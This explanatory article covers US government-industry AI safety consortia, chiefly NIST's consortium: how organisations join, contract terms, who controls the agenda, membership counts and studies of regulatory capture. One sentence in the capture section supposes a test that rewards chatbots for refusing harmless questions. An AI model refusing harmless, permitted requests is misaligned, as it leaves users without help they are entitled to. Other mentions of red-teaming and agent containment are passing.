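# Government-industry AI safety consortia: who belongs, what they do and to whom they answer

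## What is a government-industry AI safety consortium?

A government-industry AI safety consortium is a group of companies, universities, non-profits and public bodies that works with a government agency on ways to test artificial intelligence systems and manage their risks. Members contribute expertise, data, software and sometimes their own AI models, while the agency hosts meetings, sets the agenda and lends the group its standing as a public institution. Consortia mostly write test methods, guidance and draft technical standards. They do not license AI models and cannot order a company to withdraw one.

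The main example is the AI Safety Institute Consortium in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, called for members in November 2023 and renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. NIST has no general power to regulate AI. At the launch, NIST (2024) said the first members included developers of advanced AI systems and hardware, large companies and start-ups, academic teams, civil society groups and representatives of professions that use AI.

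The consortium began as an offshoot of the US AI Safety Institute, and people easily confuse the two. The institute is a small government office that studies and tests advanced AI systems, and the consortium is the much larger group of outside organisations that NIST gathered to support it. The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes around the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at the start of November 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from the name. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second change came after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, wherever they used to say AI. Scientists use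 that term for a system better than humans at every task, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Most writing about the institute predates the order and calls it CAISI.

### Evaluations, benchmarks and standards

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Testers may attack a chatbot with prompts designed to make it break its safety rules, which is called red-teaming. They may also measure "uplift" by giving two groups of people the same task, letting only one group use the AI system, and seeing how much better that group does. Uplift matters most when the task is dangerous, such as work with pathogens. The methods for measuring it are still unsettled, and on 24 November 2026 the American institute asked the public to comment on a draft about them, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best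 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems, or two versions of one system a year apart, can be compared. Benchmarks become less reliable when their questions leak. AI models learn from huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and a model trained on text that includes the questions can score well without having the skill being tested. In July 2026, NIST unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform meant to grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). That should make leaks less likely.

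A standard is an agreed technical document that lets people who have never met make things that fit together. For example, an international standard sets the size of an A4 sheet at 210 by 297 millimetres, so the paper fits printers, folders and envelopes from unrelated manufacturers. The standard is voluntary, which means nobody has to follow it unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. Voluntary standards often become compulsory in this way. A university that accepts theses only on A4 makes the standard compulsory for its students, even though no law does.

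*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) compares AI safety with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, but the United States has no federal counterpart for AI models. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a January 2023 guide to handling the risks of AI systems, is voluntary. Much of the consortium's early work was to supply the tests and measurements that the framework lacked.

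### Why NIST wanted help, and why companies gave it

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST many AI tasks, including developing a guide to the risks of generative AI, guidance on watermarking and authenticating content, benchmarks for auditing what AI systems can do, and environments for testing them. Three days later NIST (2023) announced that it would "rely heavily" on industry and other interested parties for this work.

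NIST published the consortium's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It asked for expertise in seventeen fields, including red-teaming, psychometrics and economic analysis. It also asked for models, data and products for testing methods, infrastructure for joint projects, and rooms for visiting researchers and workshops. NIST said it meant to use these outside resources to meet the requirements of the executive order.

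VentureBeat put NIST's staff at about 3,400 and its annual budget at just over $1.6 billion in early 2024, while calling the agency underfunded. But those people had other work, and the new institute had almost no resources. A bipartisan group of senators was still asking for $10 million to help establish it. The Associated Press reports that the institute now gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, puts the ratio closer to a tenth. In November 2026 the institute had no permanent director, and the head of its parent agency was filling in.

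The companies that build the most capable models hold the models, the records of how they were trained and most of the engineers who understand them. Neither NIST nor CAISI can compel a company to share any of this, and more money would not change that. Under Biden, the leading developers agreed voluntarily to share details with the institute. The Trump administration kept that approach when it renamed the institute CAISI and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, as Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The Federation of American Scientists thinks well of CAISI's work but argues that it lacks both the resources and the powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. The Federation is not neutral, since it belongs to the consortium and wants a stronger national centre, but there is little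 dispute that CAISI lacks these powers. A consortium gives companies a setting in which they may choose to cooperate, but it does not give the government power to compel them.

It is harder to establish what the companies hope to gain, because much of the evidence comes from their own statements. Adobe was franker than most in its launch statement, which NIST published with those of other members. It said that AI systems must earn trust to be "commercially viable". Customers who cannot judge an AI product may be more willing to buy it if it has passed a test that somebody else designed. Firms probably also join because helping to write a test method lets them learn early what buyers and officials may ask for, and argue against requirements they would find hard to meet. NIST itself listed reducing "market uncertainties" among its aims in 2023.

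Companies also get a primary point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems, which is the institute's role according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. At least one developer, OpenAI, seems to value this, since it has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

Membership is not an endorsement, however. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) contains the only statement that members may make about their participation. The statement includes a warning that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium and does not endorse any.

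### Who can change the rules

Quite different kinds of organisation are called consortia, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask who can change the rules.

NIST directs the US consortium. The agency wrote the founding notice, chooses among applicants, signs a contract with each member and decides which subjects members work on. In May 2026 it renamed the consortium and shifted its remit from safety towards measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. As FedScoop explained in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST was acting on a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, the policy programme that the Trump administration published in July 2025. A consortium that an agency convenes and directs is answerable, through the agency, to elected officials,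 so an election can change its direction.

By contrast, the member companies of an industry-owned body found it, pay for it and choose its leaders, while officials deal with it from outside. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. If such a body also enforces rules on its members, it is a self-regulatory organisation, sometimes overseen by a public regulator. Leading AI companies were planning a standards body of their own in autumn 2026. The White House has left room for one, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may permit industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Members of an industry body can bind one another to duties that NIST cannot impose, but they can also agree to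 relax those duties.

Mixed bodies place officials on the board or alongside it, and the officials' influence depends largely on whether they can vote. An official with a vote can help defeat a proposal, while one who merely attends can object and report back. Governments have the weaker role at ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, where a committee of governments advises the board and sends it a non-voting representative.

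Public bodies can also belong to a consortium without making it mixed in this sense. NIST's member list for the US consortium includes the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the State of Kansas's information technology office. Both take part as members, as the companies do, and NIST's 2023 notice did not provide for a governing board. A body of one type can also belong to a consortium of another type. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a member of NIST's consortium.

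### The US consortium since 2023

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | NIST publishes the founding notice and calls for members | NIST |
| 8 February 2024 | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces the launch, with more than 200 members | NIST |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute as CAISI | Investing News Network |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration includes the consortium in its AI Action Plan | FedScoop |
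| 29 May 2026 | NIST renames the consortium and calls for new members | NIST |
| August 2026 | NIST expects the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" | NIST |

It is unclear whether they did resume in August, as NIST forecast at the end of July. The activity since then has been either clerical or only planned. NIST updated its member list on 20 October 2026. It has also reworded the page where organisations apply, which now gives the aim as a measurement science "for super intelligence" and still invites letters of interest. More substantially, NIST plans to convene a "Task Group 8" through the consortium, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). MeriTalk reported the plan in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* and noted that the road map set no deadlines for the work. NIST had listed only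 six task groups in July, so it has evidently been adding to its plans, but this does not show that any group has met.

Membership figures for the consortium vary by date. More than 600 organisations had sent letters of interest by the deadline of 15 January 2024, and NIST had signed up more than 200 by the launch three weeks later, with others still to be admitted. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* gives the highest figure, "more than 290", for December 2024, when members first met in person, at the University of Maryland. BABL AI, an AI auditing firm that sent a consultant, put the number at 280 and dated the meeting to 3 December, while NIST dated it to 7 December. The firm's date is more likely to be right, since 7 December was a Saturday. The consortium was closed to new members at the time of the meeting. NIST expected to start a new round of applications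 in 2025 but did not call for new members until May 2026.

With that call the figure became "more than 280". In the notice of 29 May, NIST (2026) used this number for the organisations that the old consortium had brought together, not for current members. The list of 20 October 2026 has only 190 entries, and three universities (Duquesne, Albany and Buffalo) appear to be on it twice. BABL AI is no longer there. On the list itself, NIST gives no reason for the drop. The amendment may explain part of it, if organisations that never signed have dropped off, but that is a guess.

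## How does an organisation join the US consortium, and who decides what it does?

An organisation belongs to the US consortium only while it has a contract in force with NIST, usually a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Congress created these agreements in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could do research with companies, universities and other outside bodies. Under a CRADA, both the laboratory and its partner may contribute staff, facilities, equipment and know-how, but only the partner may contribute money. A CRADA is therefore neither a grant nor a purchase, and organisations receive no federal money for joining the consortium.

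Many CRADAs have only two parties, a laboratory and a company, which can bargain over the terms. For a consortium, NIST writes one agreement and signs a separate copy with each member. The members have no contract among themselves that would let them outvote the agency.

The best public evidence of the terms is the contract template that NIST wrote for the original consortium in 2023 and later put online as an evaluation copy. NIST promises the current contract only to "qualifying applicants" and has since amended the terms for existing members, so the template may differ in places from what members sign today.

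### From the letter to the task group

An applicant starts with a letter of interest, which it can send by web form, email or post. NIST estimates that this takes about five minutes. The applicant describes the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. On the web form it also names a principal investigator, who will be NIST's main contact for research, and lists any project team it already has. NIST asks applicants to leave out proprietary information and will not protect any that they include. For example, a company with an unpublished way of breaking a chatbot's safety rules could say that it does red-teaming without describing the method.

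NIST influences applicants' answers even at this stage by listing the fields in which it wants expertise. It listed seventeen in 2023 and lists eleven now. The list no longer includes AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI interaction or "socio-technical methodologies" (ways of studying a system together with the people around it). Security vulnerabilities are a new addition. A research group that works on fairness can still apply, but it has to describe its work under another category, perhaps testing or governance.

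Several of the remaining fields have grand names, such as "Super Intelligence Metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement). Applicants do not need superhuman AI, because Trump's order of 29 September 2026 applies the term "super intelligence" to the same technologies that federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* explains. Programmes that predate the order keep their names, so the NIST AI Consortium still has "AI" in its name even though it now invites help with "super intelligence".

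NIST selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, a rule it set in its 2023 notice and repeated in May 2026. Taken literally, the rule puts a small charity ahead of a large developer that writes a day later. But NIST also screens and verifies every applicant under its "internal processes and procedures" before inviting it to sign. Its FAQ gives no criteria for this, so outsiders cannot check whether NIST follows the first-come, first-served rule.

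More than 600 organisations wrote to NIST in the first round of applications. At least half did not get in or lost interest, but it is unclear how many NIST rejected. Some may have decided against joining after reading the contract. Others waited a long time for an answer. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), last updated in June 2025, nearly seventeen months after the deadline, still promised to tell earlier applicants whether the agency had selected or declined them.

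NIST now accepts letters at any time and reviews them in rounds, probably two a year, so an organisation that just misses one round may wait about six months for the next. The first round was due to begin within 60 days of the notice of 29 May 2026.

A successful applicant then signs the CRADA. Whoever signs must have legal authority to bind the organisation. The director of a small non-profit may both lead the research and sign, but the lead researcher at a large company usually lacks that authority, so the contract goes to the lawyers.

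Under the 2023 template, each member pays $1,000 a year, but this fee may no longer apply. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an unofficial summary of the May notice, says there is "no cost to join". This is weak evidence that NIST has dropped the fee, because PolicyRisk may only mean that applying is free, and NIST's 2023 notice also left out the fee even though the template included it.

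The member must also name in the contract every person who will take part, including those who help informally or briefly and those who assist with the research without ever dealing with NIST or another member. Whenever the team changes, NIST has to issue an amendment, and a newcomer cannot start until NIST has returned the fully signed copy. This probably caused delays in the summer of 2026. NIST expected work to resume in August, but it would not issue amendments for new team members until it had finished a round of amendments for the whole consortium.

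In the last step, NIST's consortium manager assigns the applicant to a group. In July 2026 NIST was preparing six task groups, on subjects ranging from templates for documenting AI systems to chemical and biological security. An applicant can propose a role, but it has to do so without seeing the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes, which NIST shares only with members. Research on national security would take place in separate groups, and according to PolicyRisk, NIST has sole discretion over who joins them.

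### Foreign organisations, public bodies and individuals

Foreign organisations may join, and NIST encourages them to apply. They go through the same kind of screening as American ones. The statute on CRADAs requires federal laboratories to prefer businesses located in the United States but does not exclude others.

Ownership matters more after a member has signed. NIST may end the contract at once if control of the member passes to a foreign company or government, or if a member already under foreign control passes to another foreign owner. If a German company bought an American start-up in the consortium, NIST could remove the start-up the same day, even though the German company could have applied to join itself. The rule makes sense if it is meant to let NIST screen the new owner before the work continues. A contract for another consortium, at NIST's cybersecurity centre, contains the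 same clause, so it is probably standard wording rather than something NIST wrote for AI companies.

Some bodies cannot legally sign a CRADA. Other federal agencies, for example, are excluded because the statute defines the outside partner as a non-federal party. NIST may, at its discretion, let such a body take part under a different agreement, which is presumably how the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency came to be on the member list. It is unclear from the notices whether these agreements have the same terms on fees and inventions.

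Individuals cannot join, because NIST accepts only organisations that are legal entities. A professor can take part only through a university that signs the contract. An independent researcher who has registered a company could presumably apply in the company's name. The rule has a practical justification, since the contract contains obligations that few people would want to take on personally. But it also means that the consortium hears from independent critics only if an organisation is willing to name them in its contract.

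### Who has the last word

The 2023 template gives the consortium manager, who works for NIST, final authority over all decisions, including the assignment of members to groups. Steering committees help plan the work, but the manager can overrule them.

Members have a somewhat larger role in another NIST consortium, where each has at least one representative on a steering committee, serving a renewable one-year term. The committee discusses the research plan and tracks technical progress. The AI template does not guarantee every member a seat. A committee representing all of the AI consortium's some 200 members would be unwieldy for planning, so the difference may have more to do with size than with distrust. The consortium manager has the final say in both consortia, so a seat would not give a member control.

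The manager works within limits set by NIST, which reserves the right to change the consortium's activities as its own priorities and those of the US government change. NIST chose some of the subject areas to match what it calls "current domestic priorities". PolicyRisk lists thirteen areas from the May notice, including agriculture, energy, law enforcement and high-security data centres. A member that joined in 2024 to work on the risks of the most advanced models may find that the government now wants the consortium to work on other subjects.

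NIST can easily make such a change because it has the power to amend the contract. Under the template, it can propose the same amendment to every member and end the membership of any that does not sign. Members can object, and NIST may listen, but a member that still disagrees has to accept the new terms or leave. Members cannot block an amendment, either individually or by a vote.

There is a good case for giving NIST this much control. The members include direct competitors, firms that sell AI systems and groups that campaign against some uses of them. If each had a veto, a company could stall work on any test that it expected its own model to fail. A public agency that makes the final decisions is also easier to hold responsible than a committee of 200. The requirement that amendments be identical for all members protects the smaller ones, because a large developer cannot use the amendment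 procedure to get a private exemption in return for, say, access to a valuable model.

Members, however, have little security. An organisation may put a year of work into a method and then see NIST drop the subject. It has no contractual right to make the agency continue, and NIST does not guarantee that it will use what members submit. This matters more because NIST's priorities are unstable. They shifted considerably between 2023 and 2026, after a change of president.

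Either side may also end the contract on 30 days' written notice. NIST could lose one of many consultancies and carry on almost as before, but losing one of the few companies that build the most capable models would hurt far more. The large developers therefore have some leverage that is not written into the template. They can use it without leaving, since a member that dislikes a project can put little effort into it. As a result, whoever has final authority over the consortium is mostly limited to choosing among things that members are willing to do.

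### What members give and what they get

Members must make an intellectual contribution as well as pay the $1,000 fee, so a firm cannot join just to listen. Offering only a room for workshops would probably not meet the requirement. The rule keeps out organisations that only want to advertise their membership, but it also excludes some that could benefit from observing, such as a patients' group with an interest in medical AI but no technical staff.

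The terms on inventions are unusual for a CRADA. Under an ordinary CRADA, the statute entitles the partner to an option on an exclusive licence, in an agreed field, for any invention that the laboratory's employees help to make. This option is one of the main reasons companies sign such agreements. Members of the AI consortium instead agree to dedicate inventions to the public domain, so nobody holds a patent on them and anyone may use them without paying, including companies that never joined.

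If a member's engineer, while working in a task group, invents a reliable way to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during its training, the template prevents the company from using a patent to charge laboratories that run the check or to refuse a rival a licence. This suits a body whose work is supposed to end up in standards, because a test method spreads more easily when nobody has to pay for it. It also gives companies a reason to do their most valuable inventing elsewhere. A firm that expects to make money from a new testing tool will probably finish and patent it before coming to the consortium. The dedication covers inventions that come out of the joint work, so a developer that lends a model for a test does not give the model away.

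Members also indemnify the government, promising to cover certain losses if their part in the work leads to a claim against it. This is routine for a company with insurance and a legal department, but more worrying for a charity with a few months' money in the bank, even if a claim is unlikely. Public universities can have trouble agreeing to it because many American states restrict the power of public bodies to promise indemnities.

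In return, members get to work with NIST's staff and with one another, and have a chance to influence drafts before outsiders see them. NIST does not endorse their products, and it controls what they may say publicly about their membership. Most of the benefit thus comes from taking part, so a member that signs the contract and pays its $1,000 but has nobody free to attend gets very little.

### The same contract for a small non-profit and a large developer

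This example estimates what the consortium's terms, which are equal on paper, cost a non-profit with 10 employees and an AI developer with 5,000. Both sign the same CRADA and pay the same fee. The non-profit can spare one researcher for half a day a week. The developer sends six people for a day a week each, one for each task group that NIST listed in July. These staffing figures are assumptions, and so are the hourly costs in the table, which are meant to include salaries and overheads. The estimate uses a year of 48 working weeks.

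| | Small non-profit | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Employees (assumed) | 10 | 5,000 |
| People taking part (assumed) | 1 | 6 |
| Hours per person per week (assumed) | 4 | 8 |
| Cost of an hour (assumed) | $75 | $150 |
| Hours per year | 192 | 2,304 |
| Cost of staff time per year | $14,400 | $345,600 |
| Yearly fee | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Fee compared with cost of staff time | 6.9% | 0.3% |

The fee is a greater burden for the non-profit, but still a small part of the cost. If NIST waived it, the non-profit could pay for about 13 more hours of its researcher's time, or a little over three weeks of attendance at the assumed rate, so a waiver would barely change who does the work.

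Staff time makes a much bigger difference. The developer contributes twelve times as many hours as the non-profit, but these are only 0.024% of its employees' working time, compared with 1% for the non-profit. Relative to its size, the non-profit contributes about forty times as much staff time but takes part in only one of the six groups. To match the developer's hours, it would need 48 hours a week, which is more than the full-time work of one of its ten employees.

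Different assumptions would change these numbers. A developer might send one junior policy officer, and a non-profit with a grant for this purpose might send three experts. The hours also measure only attendance, and a well-prepared researcher who attends for half a day may achieve more than six poorly prepared people. But even quite large changes to the assumptions would leave a gap. If the developer sent only two people, it would still put in four times as many hours as the non-profit.

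The consortium manager, who assigns members to groups, could offset some of this by limiting a large company to two groups or by making sure that every group has members from outside the industry. NIST does not explain in its notices or its FAQ how the manager makes these choices. The naming rule also causes more trouble for the non-profit than for the developer. If the non-profit's only researcher resigns, the organisation drops out of the work until NIST has processed an amendment for the successor, while a resignation at the developer removes one person out of six.

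### What NIST changed in 2026

In 2026 NIST used its power to amend the contracts of the whole consortium. It wrote in its May notice that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments reflecting the group's new direction, but in a press release the same day it said they "must sign". The two statements are compatible under the template contract, since NIST asks each member to sign and can end the membership of any that refuses.

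By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all original members "with active CRADAs". The phrase suggests that some of the original CRADAs were no longer in force, which would help to explain why the member list has shrunk. Some organisations may have left before the amendment existed, in which case we can't infer from their absence whether they objected to it.

NIST has confirmed only a few of the changes. The amendment updates the agreements to reflect the new name and scope. It also contains the current wording of the one statement members may make about their participation. According to that statement, the consortium's methods are to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". In the 2023 notice, the aim was to "promote development of trustworthy AI and its responsible use".

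The full text of the amendment does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether NIST also changed the fee, the rule on inventions, the indemnity or the consortium manager's powers. NIST describes the amendment as a response to the new direction, which would not require changes to any of these, and its FAQ still contains the rule that members must name every participant, so most of the 2023 terms have probably survived. An organisation cannot easily check this before it applies, because NIST offers applicants the contract only once they qualify.

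## Who are the members, and how much influence do companies have?

Companies make up just over half of the US consortium's members, or close to three-fifths counting their trade bodies. These proportions barely changed between the first member list, which NIST published in February 2024, and the October 2026 list, although two in five of the original members had gone by then. Companies' influence is much harder to establish than their number, because the lists don't show who shapes the work.

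### Counting the members

The table below sorts members by type of organisation. AI developers are companies that train generative or general-purpose models and offer them under their own names. Other companies include banks, consultancies, defence contractors and firms that sell tools for testing AI. Trade and industry bodies are organisations whose members are mainly firms. Universities include colleges and university research centres. Any other organisation outside business and government falls under "civil society, labour and other non-profits", a very mixed group.

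Each organisation counts once, and a subsidiary with its own entry, such as Microsoft's GitHub, counts as a separate organisation. The 2024 list has 225 entries, but Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, appears twice, and the universities of Oklahoma and Buffalo each have two research centres listed, which leaves 222 organisations. The 2026 list has 190 entries, but three universities appear twice, which leaves 187.

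| Type of member | February 2024 | Gone by October 2026 | New by October 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 17 (8%) | 4 | 2 | 15 (8%) |
| Other companies | 100 (45%) | 49 | 31 | 82 (44%) |
| Trade and industry bodies | 14 (6%) | 1 | 1 | 14 (7%) |
| Universities | 36 (16%) | 8 | 13 | 41 (22%) |
| Civil society, labour and other non-profits | 52 (23%) | 26 | 7 | 33 (18%) |
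| Government bodies | 3 (1%) | 2 | 1 | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 222 | 90 | 55 | 187 |

The government bodies in 2024 were the technology departments of California and Kansas and the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. Neither list includes a city or county, although MeriTalk wrote that the membership included local governments. A local government may have joined and left between the two dates.

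Some members fit more than one category. The Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI count as non-profits, although they train models. Adobe, Databricks and Salesforce count as developers, although most of their business is other software, and so does Hugging Face, which is best known for hosting other people's models. MLCommons, the Linux Foundation's AI group and the Coalition for Health AI count as industry bodies, although they also work with people outside industry. The non-profits also include the Partnership on AI, although companies are among its partners; two large health providers, Kaiser Permanente and the Cleveland Clinic; and FISTA, an innovation park in Oklahoma. BSI Group America, an arm of Britain's standards body, counts as a company because it sells certification. Sorting these cases differently could put the 2024 share of companies and industry bodies anywhere from 57% to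 62%.

Non-profits fell from 23% to 18% of the membership. There is little sign in the counts that they left in protest at the consortium's new direction, because about half of the "other companies" have gone too. The two groups differ more in how many newcomers they gained, with 31 companies joining but only 7 non-profits. Most AI developers (13 of 17) and industry bodies (13 of 14) are still on the list.

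The new companies include Oracle, Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, and several defence contractors, among them Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX. Some may have joined in 2024, before the change of government, so the consortium's new remit may not explain all the additions.

No labour organisation is still a member. The only one in 2024 was the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the main American trade union federation, and NIST marked it as provisional, so it may never have joined fully. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three groups that work on civil rights or the social effects of technology (Data & Society, UnidosUS and the Leadership Conference Education Fund) are also no longer members. But the Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance remain, and new members include Black in AI, the World Privacy Forum and the Future of Life Institute,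 which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

### Why a headcount does not measure influence

NIST makes the final decisions, so members do not vote and 41 universities cannot outvote 15 AI developers. A member's influence depends on what it contributes and how often it attends. If a task group needs to test a method on one of the most capable models, the few companies that own such models matter more to it than dozens of consultancies.

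A company can also take part in several ways at once. Microsoft is a member in its own name, through GitHub, and through the Frontier Model Forum, which it helped found. These appear in the table as three members of three different types.

Even when companies make up a large share of a consortium's members, they do not form a bloc, because their interests differ. A bank that buys AI systems would probably want tests that expose a product's faults, while the seller may prefer gentler ones. Firms that sell testing would gain from more testing, whoever makes the model.

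Some of the non-profits also depend on the developers. METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, is funded by donations and has a public policy on conflicts of interest, but it reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them for its research. METR is one of the members best able to check a developer's claims, and it partly depends on developers for the means to do so. This does not make its findings unreliable.

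The number of people each member sends would be a better measure of influence than the number of members. NIST must have these figures, because every participant's name is in a contract. A record of who drafted each text and whose objections changed it would be better still.

### What members said they wanted

The launch statements that NIST published in February 2024 are publicity, but they show what different members hoped the consortium would do. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, welcomed it as a step towards "empirical risk-mitigation" and wanted to help advance the science of AI evaluation. Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models, looked forward to NIST's work on standards for evaluations. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risk, wanted help with the more pointed question of whether a given frontier system is "safe enough".

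Large developers talked more about common standards. Meta thought cooperation between industry, government and civil society essential for developing them, and Google hoped to align responsible AI practices around the world. Microsoft promised "long-term, active engagement" and mentioned measurement and cybersecurity. Amazon was the most direct about its interests, saying it wanted to help inform international standards "in the interest of our customers". That interest is legitimate. A company that sells in many countries saves money if those countries all accept the same test, and its customers may benefit too.

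NIST's collection of statements includes none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple or Nvidia. The Frontier Model Forum represented OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly. In *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*, the Forum called processes involving many kinds of organisation "vital" for safe and trustworthy AI.

Several smaller companies recommended the kinds of products they sell. SonarSource, whose software checks code for faults, wrote that code produced by AI "must be thoroughly scanned and reviewed" before use. Digimarc, a watermarking firm, pointed out that robust digital watermarks were already available. Both may well be right, but they would probably win customers if NIST included such advice in its guidance.

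UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation, hoped that affected communities would have "a powerful seat at the table". Data & Society wanted the consortium to consider, from the earliest stages of its work, how people and institutions use AI. Neither group is on the 2026 list, and NIST no longer asks applicants for expertise in fairness or socio-technical methods. The two groups may have concluded that they were not getting what they wanted, or they may have run out of staff time or never signed the amendment.

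Outsiders cannot easily learn whether the remaining members are satisfied, because the amended contract restricts members to one approved statement about the consortium. NIST also tells members to submit opinion articles for review before publishing them.

### When influence becomes capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in a policy that harms the public interest. Suppose a developer tells NIST that a draft test would reward chatbots for refusing harmless questions, and NIST corrects the test. The company has influenced the result, but the public benefits, so this is not capture. It would be capture if a developer persuaded NIST to drop a sound test that the developer's own model was going to fail.

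The classic theory, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, is that established companies support overly strict rules, such as licences and other costly requirements, because these keep new competitors out. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues were more worried that industry would get weak AI rules or none at all, and only three mentioned effects on competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also doubts that the classic theory applies to AI, because technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out rivals. It adds that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups with something to lose, including hospitals, universities, lawyers and the media. The paper uses this to argue against such a regulator, but the point also applies to the consortium, whose members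 include banks, health providers and law firms.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024, just as the consortium was starting. They spoke to researchers, people with experience in Congress, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the team then coded the transcripts independently.

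Agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered influence over academic research, and nine covered "information management", where companies withhold or selectively release information. The social or intellectual status of industry figures and influence over the media each came up in seven.

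These numbers count the interviews that covered each method, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list may prompt answers they would not have thought of themselves. Most interviewees did not believe that US AI policy had been captured, though many worried about the amount of industry influence. The study itself came from a centre at RAND, a research organisation that is a member of the consortium.

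Later evidence is mixed. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal consultations and proposed rules about AI. Allowing for the length of the comments, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. These results contradict the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators by controlling information.

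This is good evidence about comments but weaker evidence about companies' overall influence. Counting citations misses companies' unpublished knowledge, which gives developers their advantage. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry also has a large advantage in lobbying, in the media and in testimony to Congress.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more worried, and think that policymakers and the public should treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing law. These instances help show what to look for, but they do not establish how common capture is, because news articles are not a random sample of what companies do. The study also does not try to measure how far capture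 has gone.

### How companies could steer the consortium

None of these studies examines how the consortium works internally. Its rules and membership show where companies could influence the work, but they are not evidence that a company has weakened or blocked a test. Most of what follows is therefore about possible influence.

The largest documented change of agenda came from the government, when NIST followed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and moved the consortium's remit away from safety. Several of the task groups that NIST announced in May 2026 also serve government programmes. One supports NIST's own project on the risks and impacts of AI, and another works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on language models for intelligence analysis. This suggests that officials have more control over the agenda than members do. But companies can also lobby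 the White House, and Birhane and colleagues quote a coalition of campaign groups that accused "Big Tech interests" of writing the Action Plan. The coalition opposed the plan, but if its accusation is even partly true, industry influenced the consortium's agenda from outside the consortium.

Members can exert influence more directly in the task group on evaluation and measurement methods, which is to decide which gaps in the science deserve priority. Companies might favour questions they already know how to answer. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that AI companies treat the diversity of people in generated pictures as "the holy grail" of ethics, when it is a tiny part of the problem. The task group could make a similar mistake if it perfected a measure that suits developers and neglected harms that are harder to count. NIST says it wants contributions from many types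 of organisation, which would reduce this risk if enough of them take part.

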